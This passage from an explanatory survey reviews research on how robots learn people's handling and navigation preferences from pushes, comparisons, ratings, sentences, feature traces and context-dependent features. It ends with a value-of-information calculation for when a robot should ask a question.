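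Nobody can observe people's real values, so Wang used two substitute tests. In the first, the network had to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and an error score of 0 meant a perfect match. In the second, it had to predict how soon the person would intervene.

| Comparisons used for training | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| How people corrected | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
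| When people corrected | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

The correction was more useful than its timing for inferring the goal, but the timing was more useful for predicting the next correction. A method that combined the two did well on both tests, including with people whose data it had not trained on. Using the timing takes no extra effort from the person, since she has to step in at some moment anyway.

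The form of the value function mattered even more. When Wang replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in inferring the goal rose to 1.57 for the first kind of comparison and 2.10 for the second. Most methods for learning from pushes also use weighted sums, so they may have the same problem, though the features in this study were quite different from theirs. They described things like progress towards the goal and the smoothness of the motion, and none concerned fragile objects or hot liquids.

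That also limits what the study shows about handling. The study tested whether a robot can infer where an object should go, which is easier than inferring how to carry it there. The assumption that a motion gets steadily worse is also doubtful if the person was looking away or hesitated to touch a moving machine. Wang acknowledges that no robot used the learned values to change its behaviour, so it is still unknown whether doing so would reduce how often people have to correct it.

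### Choosing between two motions

To push the robot's arm, the cook has to stand within reach of it while it moves, which is dangerous if the arm is holding a knife. For a comparison, the robot shows her two motions, A and B, and she picks the better one. She can do this from across the room or from a video.

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the robot needs a rule for how often someone will choose the option she really likes better. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

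P(A is chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two motions. If they are equal, she picks each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change how often she picks A.

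To learn, the robot looks for the reward function that makes the person's actual choices most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and she picks A, one step of this search changes the weights as follows:

w_new = w + α(1 − P)[φ(A) − φ(B)]

This resembles the update for corrections, except that the step is multiplied by 1 − P, which makes it larger when the choice is more surprising. The robot takes 27 per cent of a full step if it gave A a 73 per cent chance, and 95 per cent of one if it gave A only a 5 per cent chance.

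A comparison is easy to make but gives the robot little information. Suppose one motion carries a knife past the cook at a distance of 60 centimetres and takes eight seconds, while the other passes at 20 centimetres and takes four. If she picks the first, she may want more distance, a slower arm, or both. The robot needs more comparisons to find out, preferably between motions that differ in only one respect. Her choice also doesn't show whether she would accept either motion, since both may have alarmed her.

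### Handing over a bottle

Ratings can provide information that comparisons leave out. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016), an early study of handovers, a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand passed a 1.5-litre water bottle to someone who walked up and took it. The person then rated the handover from 1 to 10 or compared it with another one.

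The robot had to choose seven settings, including how stiffly the arm resisted movement in each direction and how readily the fingers let go. Few people could specify such settings, but anyone can tell whether a bottle came away easily. The context was how fast the person's hand approached, usually between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, as measured by a camera.

Kupcsik and colleagues fitted a single reward model to both comparisons and ratings. For comparisons, they used a normal curve instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic one, which has much the same effect. They treated each rating as the true reward plus random error. The model could estimate the reward of settings the robot had never tried, so the robot needed far fewer handovers to learn. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad, presumably because extremes are easy to place on a scale.

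In five separate runs of the whole process, the average expected reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. The robot learned to keep its arm softer, which let people turn the bottle quickly, and to grip more firmly. At first, its fingers started to open when the person supported half the bottle's weight, but by the end they waited for 80 per cent. The best settings also depended on speed. When a hand moved at 1 metre per second, the robot more than halved its vertical stiffness, which lowered the force on the person's arm.

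This is good evidence that comparisons and ratings can tune details that people couldn't put into numbers, and that the right details change with the context. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, because the scores come from the robot's own model of the feedback, and Kupcsik and colleagues tested only one object with a small number of people. The process was also slow. Each run needed 40 handovers before the first update and ten more for each later update, which is a lot to ask of an everyday user.

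### Combining demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A person teaching a robot will probably want to use more than one kind of feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) noticed that demonstrations, corrections and preferences can all be expressed as comparisons, so a robot can learn a single reward function from all three.

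For a demonstration, the robot makes small random changes to the path the person showed it, and assumes that the original is better than the altered versions. For a correction, it assumes that the corrected segment is better than both the segment it replaced and altered versions of itself. A comparison is already a pair of this kind. The robot then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all of these pairs. The reward function is the average of three small neural networks rather than a weighted sum of features, so nobody has to list features in advance. An optimiser then finds the trajectory with the highest score.

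Mehta and Losey first tested this with 15 simulated people, who each gave a robot six pieces of feedback to teach it to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly better results than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Among those simpler versions, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations worked best. The researchers attribute this to the fact that each correction responds to the robot's latest attempt, while all the demonstrations come before it has learned anything.

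In the user study, 15 people with an average age of 25 taught a real robot arm to carry a cup near the table, stay away from the user, or scoop and pour. Five people taught each task, and everyone used four learning methods. The unified method came closer to the intended motion than two of the others on every task, and closer than the third when the task was to stay away from the user. Participants also rated it the best learner.

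They didn't find it significantly easier to teach, though, and their answers showed no significant difference in how much they liked giving several types of feedback. Teaching with it took about ten minutes, compared with more than 15 for two of the other methods, which may explain why people preferred it to those two but not to the third. Each method used a different learning algorithm, so only the simulation isolates the benefit of mixing types of feedback.

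The simulated teachers knew the true reward and gave feedback that optimised it, so their feedback fit the method's assumption that a correction is better than slight variations of it. A person's hurried push on a moving arm often doesn't fit that assumption, and the Cornell tests showed how badly a robot can learn when it treats rough corrections as ideal.

### Naming what was better

The cook in the knife example could have explained the choice by saying, "I picked that one because it stayed farther from me." A sentence can name the feature that mattered, which a push or a choice can't do. It can also give the reason and the conditions. A robot told "Not over the laptop while it's open" learns that a closed laptop is a different case, which it would otherwise have to discover from several corrections with the lid open and closed.

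However, "farther away" might mean five centimetres or half a metre, and a robot that guesses wrong will need another sentence. A push gives a rough distance but no reason, so it makes sense to combine words with another form of input.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with language. People watch two videos of a robot side by side, name qualities such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and pick the better video for each quality rather than the better one overall. The model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately to learn a reward r(y, l), where y is the trajectory and l is the quality in words. Because the model starts from a pretrained vision-language model, it doesn't have to treat "fast" and "speed" as separate qualities.

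A VLA then trains on recorded motions and their scores. Its prompt contains the task and a number for each quality, so people can later ask for a smoother or faster motion by changing the numbers, without retraining the model.

Torne and colleagues tried this on a Franka arm, with 20 attempts per task. The table compares their robot's success rates with those of a robot that learned from overall choices between the same kind of videos, and one that imitated demonstrations and its own successful attempts.

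| Task | Named qualities | Overall choices | Imitation of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The toast example shows why overall choices can fail. In one video, the robot may pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other, it may use the spatula but drop the toast. People asked which video is better overall will disagree with each other and give inconsistent answers themselves, but anyone could easily say which was cleaner. On three of the tasks, the robot that learned from overall choices had about as many judgements to learn from, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

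The average somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. In the cube task, the right bowl changes with the request, and only the new method lets people specify the bowl in the prompt. Without that task, its lead over the imitating robot falls from 38 to 33 percentage points, which is still large.

On the toast task, people came up with their own qualities to judge. They compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgements, using 41 different names for the qualities. An overall choice took about 1.85 times as long as each of these judgements, because people watched the videos once and answered several questions. But with five judgements per pair, people spent roughly 2.7 times as long on a pair as they would have on an overall choice. Their focus also changed as the robot improved. On the shorts task, they first judged whether it made each fold at all and later concentrated on wrinkles.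 The researchers had set the qualities in advance for this task and the other two.

A cook couldn't yet use Freeform Preference Learning to correct a robot during dinner, because people judged recordings and the researchers then retrained both the reward model and the VLA on a data-centre processor. The words were also mostly labels, without conditions like "while it's open". The numbers in the prompt are relative to the recorded motions, not fixed amounts in centimetres or seconds, so a smoothness of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Somebody still has to choose these values, and Torne and colleagues list this as a limitation.

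Robots can also respond to words more directly. Torne and colleagues note that earlier systems have used language to correct a robot's plan or to identify which features matter for a task. But they argue that current VLAs can't adapt to verbal feedback in the prompt as language models can. A cook who tells such a robot to stay away from the laptop may therefore find that it moves as it did before, even though it understands the words.

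### When the robot lacks the right feature

All these forms of input can mislead a robot that has no way to represent what the person means. Suppose its only features are height and path length, and the cook pushes a cup sideways, around her laptop. This makes the path 0.2 metres longer without changing the height. If the weight on length was −1, the ordinary update with α = 1 raises it to −0.8, so the robot learns that she minds longer paths less. After six such pushes the weight would be positive, and the robot would prefer longer paths even with nothing to avoid. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because length is the only feature that changed.

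Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this either. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain that such a robot considers which of its hypotheses is correct, but not whether any of them is. If none involves laptops, it may become confident in the least wrong one. The robot should first check whether any of them explains the push. Wang describes later work by Bobu's group that estimates this, so the robot can trust a poorly fitting explanation less.

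If the robot learns nothing from such a push, it avoids the false lesson but still ignores the cook's laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) lets her teach it the missing feature. When the robot detects that its features can't account for a correction, it asks her for a feature trace. She moves the arm to a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weak, such as well off to one side. The robot assumes that the feature's value starts near 1 and decreases all the way to near 0.

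This makes a trace much more informative than a choice between two motions. A trace with 100 recorded positions gives 4,950 ordered pairs, all about the same feature, although neighbouring positions provide much of the same information. After a few traces from different directions, a neural network can learn a feature such as horizontal distance from the laptop. The robot adds this feature to the list and then learns its weight from her corrections as usual.

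*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching before the robot starts work. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the whole task. In a user study in simulation, participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive.

Another solution is Mehta and Losey's neural network, which doesn't need a list of features. They compared it with coactive learning and feature teaching in simulations of three tasks with a UR10 arm. Each task had ten simulated people who gave 20 pieces of feedback.

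When the robot already had all the right features, the neural network did as well as the other two methods or worse. When the robot lacked the feature for the laptop or for the cup's orientation, the network did better than both, even though feature teaching had received ten extra traces. When the missing feature was height above the table, the network beat feature teaching but had no significant advantage over coactive learning. When the robot had no features at all, the network outperformed both methods on every task. Mehta and Losey were testing their own method, with teachers who never made careless movements. Still, the results suggest that an incomplete feature list is harmful, although a correct one is useful.

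A robot can learn from a trace only those features that change as the arm moves. By moving the arm, the cook can show the robot what "near the laptop" means, but not that tea is hot or that a bystander is a child. A sentence is more useful for those, provided the robot can also recognise heat and children with its sensors. A neural network is also limited by what its input shows. Torne and colleagues' reward model takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, which may be too coarse to show that a cup is full to the brim.

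The forms of input in these studies have different costs for the person and leave different questions open.

| Input | What the person does | What the robot can learn | Cost to the person | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Moves the arm during the task | The direction and rough size of the change | Touching a moving arm | Which of the affected features mattered |
| Moment of the push | Nothing extra | That the motion was getting worse | None | What was getting worse |
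| Comparison | Picks the better of two motions | Which one has the higher reward | Watching both motions | Why, and whether either is acceptable |
| Rating | Scores one motion | Roughly how good it was | Using a scale consistently | Why |
| Sentence | Names a quality, reason or condition | Which feature matters and when | Finding the words | How much |
| Feature trace | Guides the arm from where a feature is strong to where it is weak | The feature itself | Several movements for each feature | How much the feature matters |

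## Does what is taught in one setting carry over to another?

A cook who has taught a robot to handle her cup well won't want to start again with every new cup or room. The Cornell tests were encouraging because robots trained on similar tasks ranked motions better at first when the object or the surroundings changed. But the robot also has to learn when a lesson applies. If the cook pushes its arm away from the stove while a burner is hot, she doesn't want it to take the same detour when the stove is cold.

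### A hot stove and a cold one

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that people often keep the same preference, such as safety before speed, while the importance of a feature shifts with the context. For example, distance from the stove matters a lot for safety when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. A robot that treats working near hot and cold stoves as separate tasks has to learn a new reward function for each. With the researchers' method, the robot instead learns the effect of heat once and reuses that knowledge in any task near the stove.

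An ordinary feature φᵢ(s), such as distance from the stove, is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot computes from the state s. The state lists where everything is, along with properties such as the stove's heat. A calibrated feature adjusts that number to the situation:

φ′ᵢ(s) = fᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

Here fᵢ is a small neural network that learns from people's answers, and its output also lies between 0 and 1. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted features:

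R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ represent what stays fixed, such as how much she cares about the stove compared with the laptop, while the effects of context are in the networks.

The values below come from the formula the researchers wrote for a simulated person. Distance runs from 0 (right at the stove) to 1 (far away). An adjusted value of 1 means the robot fully respects the wish to keep away from the stove.

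| Stove | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter heat | 0 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Half heat | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Full heat | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

When the stove is off, every position gets the same value, so the stove doesn't affect the decision. The table also shows why the robot doesn't simply multiply distance by heat. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the value by 0.74 at half heat but only 0.24 at full heat, because 0.8 is still too close when the stove is that hot.

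A designer could write such a feature by hand, as with "passing over a lit burner" in the kitchen calculation, but would have to foresee the combination. With calibrated features, the designer only needs to supply the plain distance and a state that includes the heat, and the network learns which parts of the state matter.

### Asking about one feature at a time

To train a network, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, given the context. Suppose the feature is distance from the laptop, and the robot holds an empty mug in one state and a full mug dangerously close to the laptop in the other. The person picks the state with the empty mug, whatever she thinks of the rest of the scene. The robot then fits the network to her answers using the Bradley-Terry model, with the adjusted feature in place of the usual reward.

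She can also answer that the two states are equal, which trains the network to give both the same value. This is the most direct way to teach the robot that something doesn't matter. When the stove is off, someone forced to choose between a state with the robot's hand close to it and one with the hand far away might pick the second out of habit, and the robot would learn to avoid a cold stove. Equal answers also help the robot find out what the context is. If moving the laptop never changes the answers about the stove, the network can learn to ignore the laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave equal answers ten times the weight of the others in training.

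The method was tested with a simulated Jaco arm at a table with a laptop, a stove and a person. The arm carried a light or heavy block, an empty or full cup, or a blunt or sharp utensil. Each task had three features, which for the utensil were its distance from the stove, its distance from the person and how directly it pointed at the person. The state consisted of 23 numbers, and the robot wasn't told that only the stove's heat and the object's weight, fullness or sharpness counted as context.

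The baseline robots learned one shared internal representation from ordinary comparisons, drawn from 1, 10, 25 or 50 different reward functions. They had to learn the effects of context from those same comparisons. When context affected all three features, every robot first got answers to 300 preparatory questions, then had to learn ten new reward functions from a handful of comparisons each. The table shows how often the learned reward functions ranked the better of two states higher.

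| Object | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best baseline, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best baseline, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The lead was larger, 5 to 15 percentage points, when context affected only one feature. But in that case the researchers specified the feature for their own method, so all 100 preparatory questions could be about it. The baselines had to infer it from general comparisons, so the results for all three features are the fairer test.

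Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needs a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That figure covers only the comparisons for the new reward, not the preparatory questions. Suppose one robot needs 5 comparisons per task and another needs 50, and each starts with 300 preparatory questions. After one task the totals are 305 and 350, a difference a user would hardly notice. After ten tasks they are 350 and 800. The saving therefore matters mainly for a robot that works for the same person for a long time.

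The simulated people also had preferences of exactly the form the method assumes, with fixed weights on features that vary with context. So the tests show that the method learns quickly if preferences have this form, but they can't show whether real people's preferences do.

In one failure close to the original example, the learned features didn't fully capture that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The researchers blame random sampling, which can miss important cases. The simulated heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the robot would almost never have seen a stove that was completely off.

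### What twelve people taught

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught a simulated robot their own preferences for how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect the distance of the robot's hand. For each feature, they answered 100 questions, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes, and then rated four unlabelled versions of the feature on a scale from 4 to 28.

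| Questions used for training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None (the plain distance) | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

About fifty questions, or roughly five minutes, seem to be enough to calibrate one feature. People can evidently answer these questions and recognise the result as their own. But they judged the result from a coloured map of positions rather than by watching a robot move, and nobody compared the calibrated features with those from another learning method.

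Before answering, each participant wrote down what they wanted. For the utensil, six wanted sharper things farther away. The others were more specific. For example, one wanted the knife very far away, the fork at half an arm's length and the spatula a hand's length away. For the stove, seven gave the general rule and five gave variants. The counts are rough, because one reviewer sorted the descriptions and people who wrote a general sentence may have had details in mind. Still, they are stronger evidence than the Cornell study for teaching each user separately. In that study, users were only slightly more satisfied with their own results than with other people's.

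### When the wish itself changes

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues claim that distance from a stove doesn't matter when the stove is cold, whether a person cares more about efficiency or safety. But one of their participants didn't want the robot's hand directly above the stove even when it was off. The method can handle this, because that person's network learns a different table. However, it means the effect of context also depends partly on the person, so a manufacturer can't learn it from one group of people and install it for everybody.

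Another participant wanted the hand farther away the hotter the stove was, "except when there's a spatula in hand", probably because a spatula is for cooking. Distance from the heat matters as much as before, but the robot's hand now has a reason to be near the stove. The network could still fit the participant's answers by ignoring the stove whenever the robot holds a spatula. If the robot later reused that feature when putting away a clean spatula, it could carry the spatula straight over a lit burner.

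Handing over a knife causes a similar problem, because the cook wants it kept at a distance until she wants it brought to her. It is then unclear which state better respects the distance. The robot could treat the handover as a new task with its own weights, but it has to know that the task has changed. A cook whose guests have arrived early may also start to care more about speed than about a few drops on the counter. The cup, the stove and the laptop are the same, so nothing in the robot's state shows the change, and only new weights would help.

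A robot can treat what people want as fixed and change only how much each wish matters in a given setting. This works best when the settings differ in properties the robot can sense, such as how full a cup is, how heavy a box is or how sharp a blade is, and the purpose of the movement stays the same.

### Telling a VLA what someone prefers

Calibrated features need a list of plain features to start from, and most VLAs don't have one. The easiest way to carry a preference into a new kitchen would be to put it in the VLA's prompt. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether that works. Its 312 tasks add preferences to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for robot arms.

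The benchmark has 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences, such as moving slowly or keeping away from a wine bottle, concern the robot's path. Skill preferences, such as taking a mug by its handle, concern how the robot does one step. User profiles affect what it chooses, such as dairy products or the bigger of two objects. The prompt contains the task followed by the preference.

The strongest of six VLAs was pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. It completed 97.6 per cent of the tasks when the prompt stated no preference. The table shows its results when the prompt included a preference but the model had not been trained on preferences.

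| Preference | Tasks completed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| All, as reported | 66.7% | 37.9% |

For the satisfaction score, each attempt gets a mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference, and the mark counts only if the robot completed the task. A score of 25 per cent could mean that one success in four was perfect, or that every success got ¼. The second reading is much more likely, because pi-0.5's motion and skill scores are both almost exactly a quarter of its completion rates. The same is true of the skill score for an older model, pi-0-fast. If so, pi-0.5 probably did the tasks much as it always does and got ¼ each time it completed one.

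Li and colleagues describe how people checked the marks, but they never define the level ¼, so it is unclear what a quarter mark means. One group inspected a sample of demonstrations and their labels, and a second group checked them again. The two groups at first disagreed on 11.8 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the model completes these tasks while ignoring the preference.

The overall score of 37.9 per cent is also puzzling because it is higher than all three scores it should summarise, and any average of them would lie between 19 and 25 per cent. Three other models in the same comparison have overall scores that are too high in the same way. The researchers don't explain why, so the separate scores are safer to quote.

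So a cook can't yet rely on a VLA to follow a handling preference just because it's in the prompt, as Torne and colleagues had warned. This may change quickly. The test didn't include pi-0.7, a newer model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026 and presents as steerable.

### Training on preferences, then moving the furniture

Li and colleagues next trained pi-0.5 further on demonstrations that followed the preferences. Its satisfaction score rose to 82.5 per cent, and it completed 85.0 per cent of tasks. When they kept the tasks and preferences but changed the layout of the scene, the score fell to 28.4 per cent.

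Most of this drop occurred because the robot completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks in the new layouts. Dividing satisfaction by completion gives an average mark of 0.76 per completed task, compared with 0.97 in the familiar layouts. The preference thus carried over better than the ability to do the task. The 0.76 may still overstate how well the preference carried over, since the robot probably succeeded mostly in the new layouts that looked most like the old ones.

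This kind of teaching is also far beyond what a household could provide. The benchmark averages over 100 demonstrations per task, which a program generated from recorded skills. The researchers ran about 45,000 training steps on eight graphics processors for every 4,000 demonstrations.

They also compared three ways of combining lessons about preferences with general practice on the original LIBERO tasks. Some test prompts only implied the preference. For example, the robot was told that a mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch, rather than being told to pick it up by the handle.

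| Training | Tasks completed, no preference | Satisfaction, all stated preferences | Satisfaction, motion only | Satisfaction, implied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | not reported | 82.5% | 85.4% | 42.6% |
| Both mixed together | 91.0% | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| General practice first, then preferences | 52.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 68.3% |

The bottom row matters most for a robot that learns on the job. Teaching the robot preferences after its general training made it worse at ordinary tasks, which it completed only about half the time. Mixing the two kinds of training avoided most of this decline and made the robot much better at following implied preferences. But it got worse at following preferences about motion, which are the closest to careful carrying.

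The choice of demonstrations mattered as well as their number. With about 2,250 demonstrations, the robot learned preferences better when they were spread over five layouts than when they were repeated more often in two. It also improved when the researchers added matching demonstrations without any preference, presumably because the difference between the two showed what the preference changed. A manufacturer should therefore probably demonstrate a task in many kitchens, with and without the preference, instead of repeating it in one.

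Preferences didn't combine well. After learning two separately, the robot satisfied both together in 25.0 per cent of attempts. In the reverse test, it learned one preference alone and both together, then had to follow only the other. It completed 37.5 per cent of these tasks and scored zero on the preference. So if a cook always asks for "slowly, and by the handle", the robot may not have learned what "by the handle" means.

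When two preferences contradicted each other, the robot completed 66 per cent of the tasks and scored 47.8 per cent for satisfaction, even though the score counted only the better-satisfied preference. When a preference made the task impossible, the robot achieved the task in 33.3 per cent of attempts, the preference in 29.2 per cent, and neither in the remaining 37.5 per cent, so it didn't consistently favour one over the other. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict.

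Most of the 37 preferences also don't depend on context. The instruction to slow down applies whether the robot is carrying a full cup or an empty box, and the prompt repeats it every time. *LIBERO-PeRM* measures whether a robot can obey a preference in a new scene. A robot in a real kitchen also has to know when the preference matters, which is what calibrated features are about.

### Lessons kept as text

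A robot can also store what it learns as sentences and add the relevant ones to a language model's prompt, which avoids retraining. The idea became well known through work on tidying. For *TidyBot* (2023), Wu, Antonova and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of where things belong and had it summarise them as general rules. In one example prompt, dried figs and macadamia nuts go into a plastic box, a protein bar and a chocolate bar go onto a shelf, and vinegar and peanut oil go onto the middle rack. With a rule such as "nuts and dried fruit go in the plastic box", the robot can also put away almonds, even though nobody has mentioned them.

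This lets the robot apply a preference to new objects with very little teaching. But the examples record only where each object ended up, such as a jar of oil on the right rack, and not how fast or how upright the robot carried it there.

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to feedback given during the work, using a method called In-Context Learning from Human Feedback. The user can tell the robot what was wrong or rearrange things afterwards, and a language model turns either into a written preference. When the list of preferences gets too long for the prompt, the model condenses it into more general statements about the user. The robot also gets feedback from the physical world, for instance when objects collide or it tries to put something into a closed container.

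In simulated table-tidying with 5 to 10 objects, the researchers compared this method with a version whose prompt lacked the part on learning preferences. With everyday objects, including that part raised the match in meaning between the learned sentence and the true preference from 0.39 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The score for applying the preference to new arrangements rose only from 89.0 to 93.3. With plain boxes and cylinders, that score rose from 66.7 to 85.5. The model could probably guess much of what people want for familiar objects, so learning mattered more for plain shapes, where it couldn't rely on common sense.

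The planner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2025, and its plans became less logical as the number of objects grew. A newer model would presumably plan better. The more lasting limitation is that Li and colleagues considered only preferences about the outcome, such as laying things flat instead of stacking them. As an illustration, they showed a real robot arm applying a learned preference to a new table, but they reported no success rates.

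The text can affect how an object moves only if it reaches whatever controls the arm. A VLA may ignore it, as the *LIBERO-PeRM* results show. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly, using camera images to issue one movement command at a time. All its learning took place in the prompt, with no change to its weights. The researchers call this context-space adaptation.

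After each action, a separate module compares the intended result with the actual one and records useful lessons. Each lesson includes the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and its limitations. Before the next action, the module selects the lessons that fit the current scene and turns them into short advice. If a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the camera evidence takes precedence.

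Across 12 real tasks with three attempts each, Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without any memory, 19 with a record of its earlier actions and results, and 23 with the full system. Memory clearly helped, but the full system's four extra successes could easily be luck. On three of the tasks, the full system succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, but in only 3 of 9 when it couldn't store lessons. This suggests that storing lessons helps, though the sample is small. The benefit of memory also depended on the model. On three tasks with small objects, memory raised Astra from 0 to 8 successes in 9 attempts and Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4, but it didn't help Sol 5.6.

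In one example, the robot had to move bread with tongs but couldn't see their tips. On its first attempt, it turned the tongs for a better view after 333 seconds. It stored the lesson, and on the next two attempts it moved a wrist camera into position after 88 and 83 seconds. The lesson was about how to complete the task, and the robot reused it on the same task. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether the system would remember that a particular person wants bread carried low, or apply that preference to a cake.

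The model did respond to people's words while it worked. When someone asked for more clearance, the arm rose 12.8 centimetres, and when someone asked for the left arm to get out of the way, it moved 12 centimetres while the right arm stayed still. A person could presumably teach handling preferences this way, and the lesson format, which includes conditions and limitations, seems well suited to them. But the robot needs minutes to inspect a pair of tongs, so it is too slow to react when a cook shouts.

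### Rules that know which room they belong to

The clearest attempt to store people's preferences together with their context comes from robot navigation. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects three models. The first takes a camera image and lists the room type, lighting, objects, distances and whether people are present. The second turns the user's remarks into written rules, each tied to such conditions, and can add, change or delete rules. The third picks the rules that fit the scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. A fast controller, trained beforehand to work with any such weights, then drives the robot.

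This keeps the slow models out of the moment-to-moment steering, and users can read and edit the rules. In one study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms, said how a robot should move there and rated the resulting rules. They scored the clarity of the rules from the better of two language models at 6.35 out of 7. The robot didn't act on these preferences, so the participants judged only whether it had understood them.

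The researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately, with five runs per condition in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. When they told the robot to stay far from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. With a preference for keeping clear of fragile glass bottles, its distance from the bottles rose from 0.94 to 1.06 metres, though the narrow aisles limited how far away it could stay.

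The weights also had unintended effects. In the kitchen, a preference for efficiency shortened the robot's path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, which Sethuraman and colleagues count as a success. But its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, which would not suit someone who wanted the robot out of the way quickly.

Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and converting the rules into weights took another 3.3. At its normal supermarket speed of 0.2 metres per second, the robot covers 2.6 metres in that time, which is more than the whole test route. A rule about glass bottles may therefore take effect only after the robot has passed them. The rule also depends on the model recognising the bottles. In a test on 70 photographs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the researchers chose, got the room type right 98.6 per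 cent of the time but recognised only 53.6 per cent of the objects. Newer models should do better, but at these rates a rule for the kitchen is much more likely to apply at the right time than a rule for a glass.

The robot in these tests carried nothing and was instructed again for each condition. So the experiments don't show whether a rule learned in the office would still make sense in the supermarket, or whether the four weights could be replaced by the many features that matter when an arm carries a full cup.

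A later remark may also erase a stored rule by mistake. If a cook tells the robot to hurry past her because a pan is burning, the language model may treat this as a new preference and delete her standing rule about keeping its distance. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences could cause trouble, and suggest that the robot should then check with the user before changing the rules.

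## When should a robot stop and ask?

Checking with the user before changing a stored rule makes sense, but a robot that checked everything would be exhausting to live with. A robot that doesn't know whether a cook minds a cup passing over her laptop can act on its best guess, take a cautious route that she would accept either way, or ask her. It can choose in two main ways. In the first, it estimates how much her answer would help and compares that with the trouble of asking. In the second, someone sets a target for how often the robot must be right, and it asks whenever acting alone might miss that target.

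### What an answer is worth

The value of a question is the result the robot can expect with the answer minus the best result it can expect without it. Suppose the short route over the laptop gains 1 point if the owner doesn't mind and loses 9 if she does, while going around it scores 0 either way.

If the robot thinks she minds with probability 0.3, going over has an expected result of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so without an answer it should go round and get 0. With an answer, it goes over in the 70 per cent of cases where she doesn't mind and round in the others, for an average of 0.7. The answer is therefore worth 0.7. If the probability is only 0.01, the robot should go over without asking, and an answer is worth 0.09.

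| Probability that she minds | Going over | Going round | With an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for interrupting is smaller than the value in the last column. If the penalty is 0.2 points, the robot should ask when the probability is between about 0.02 and 0.8. Without asking, it should go over when the probability is below that range and go round when it is above.

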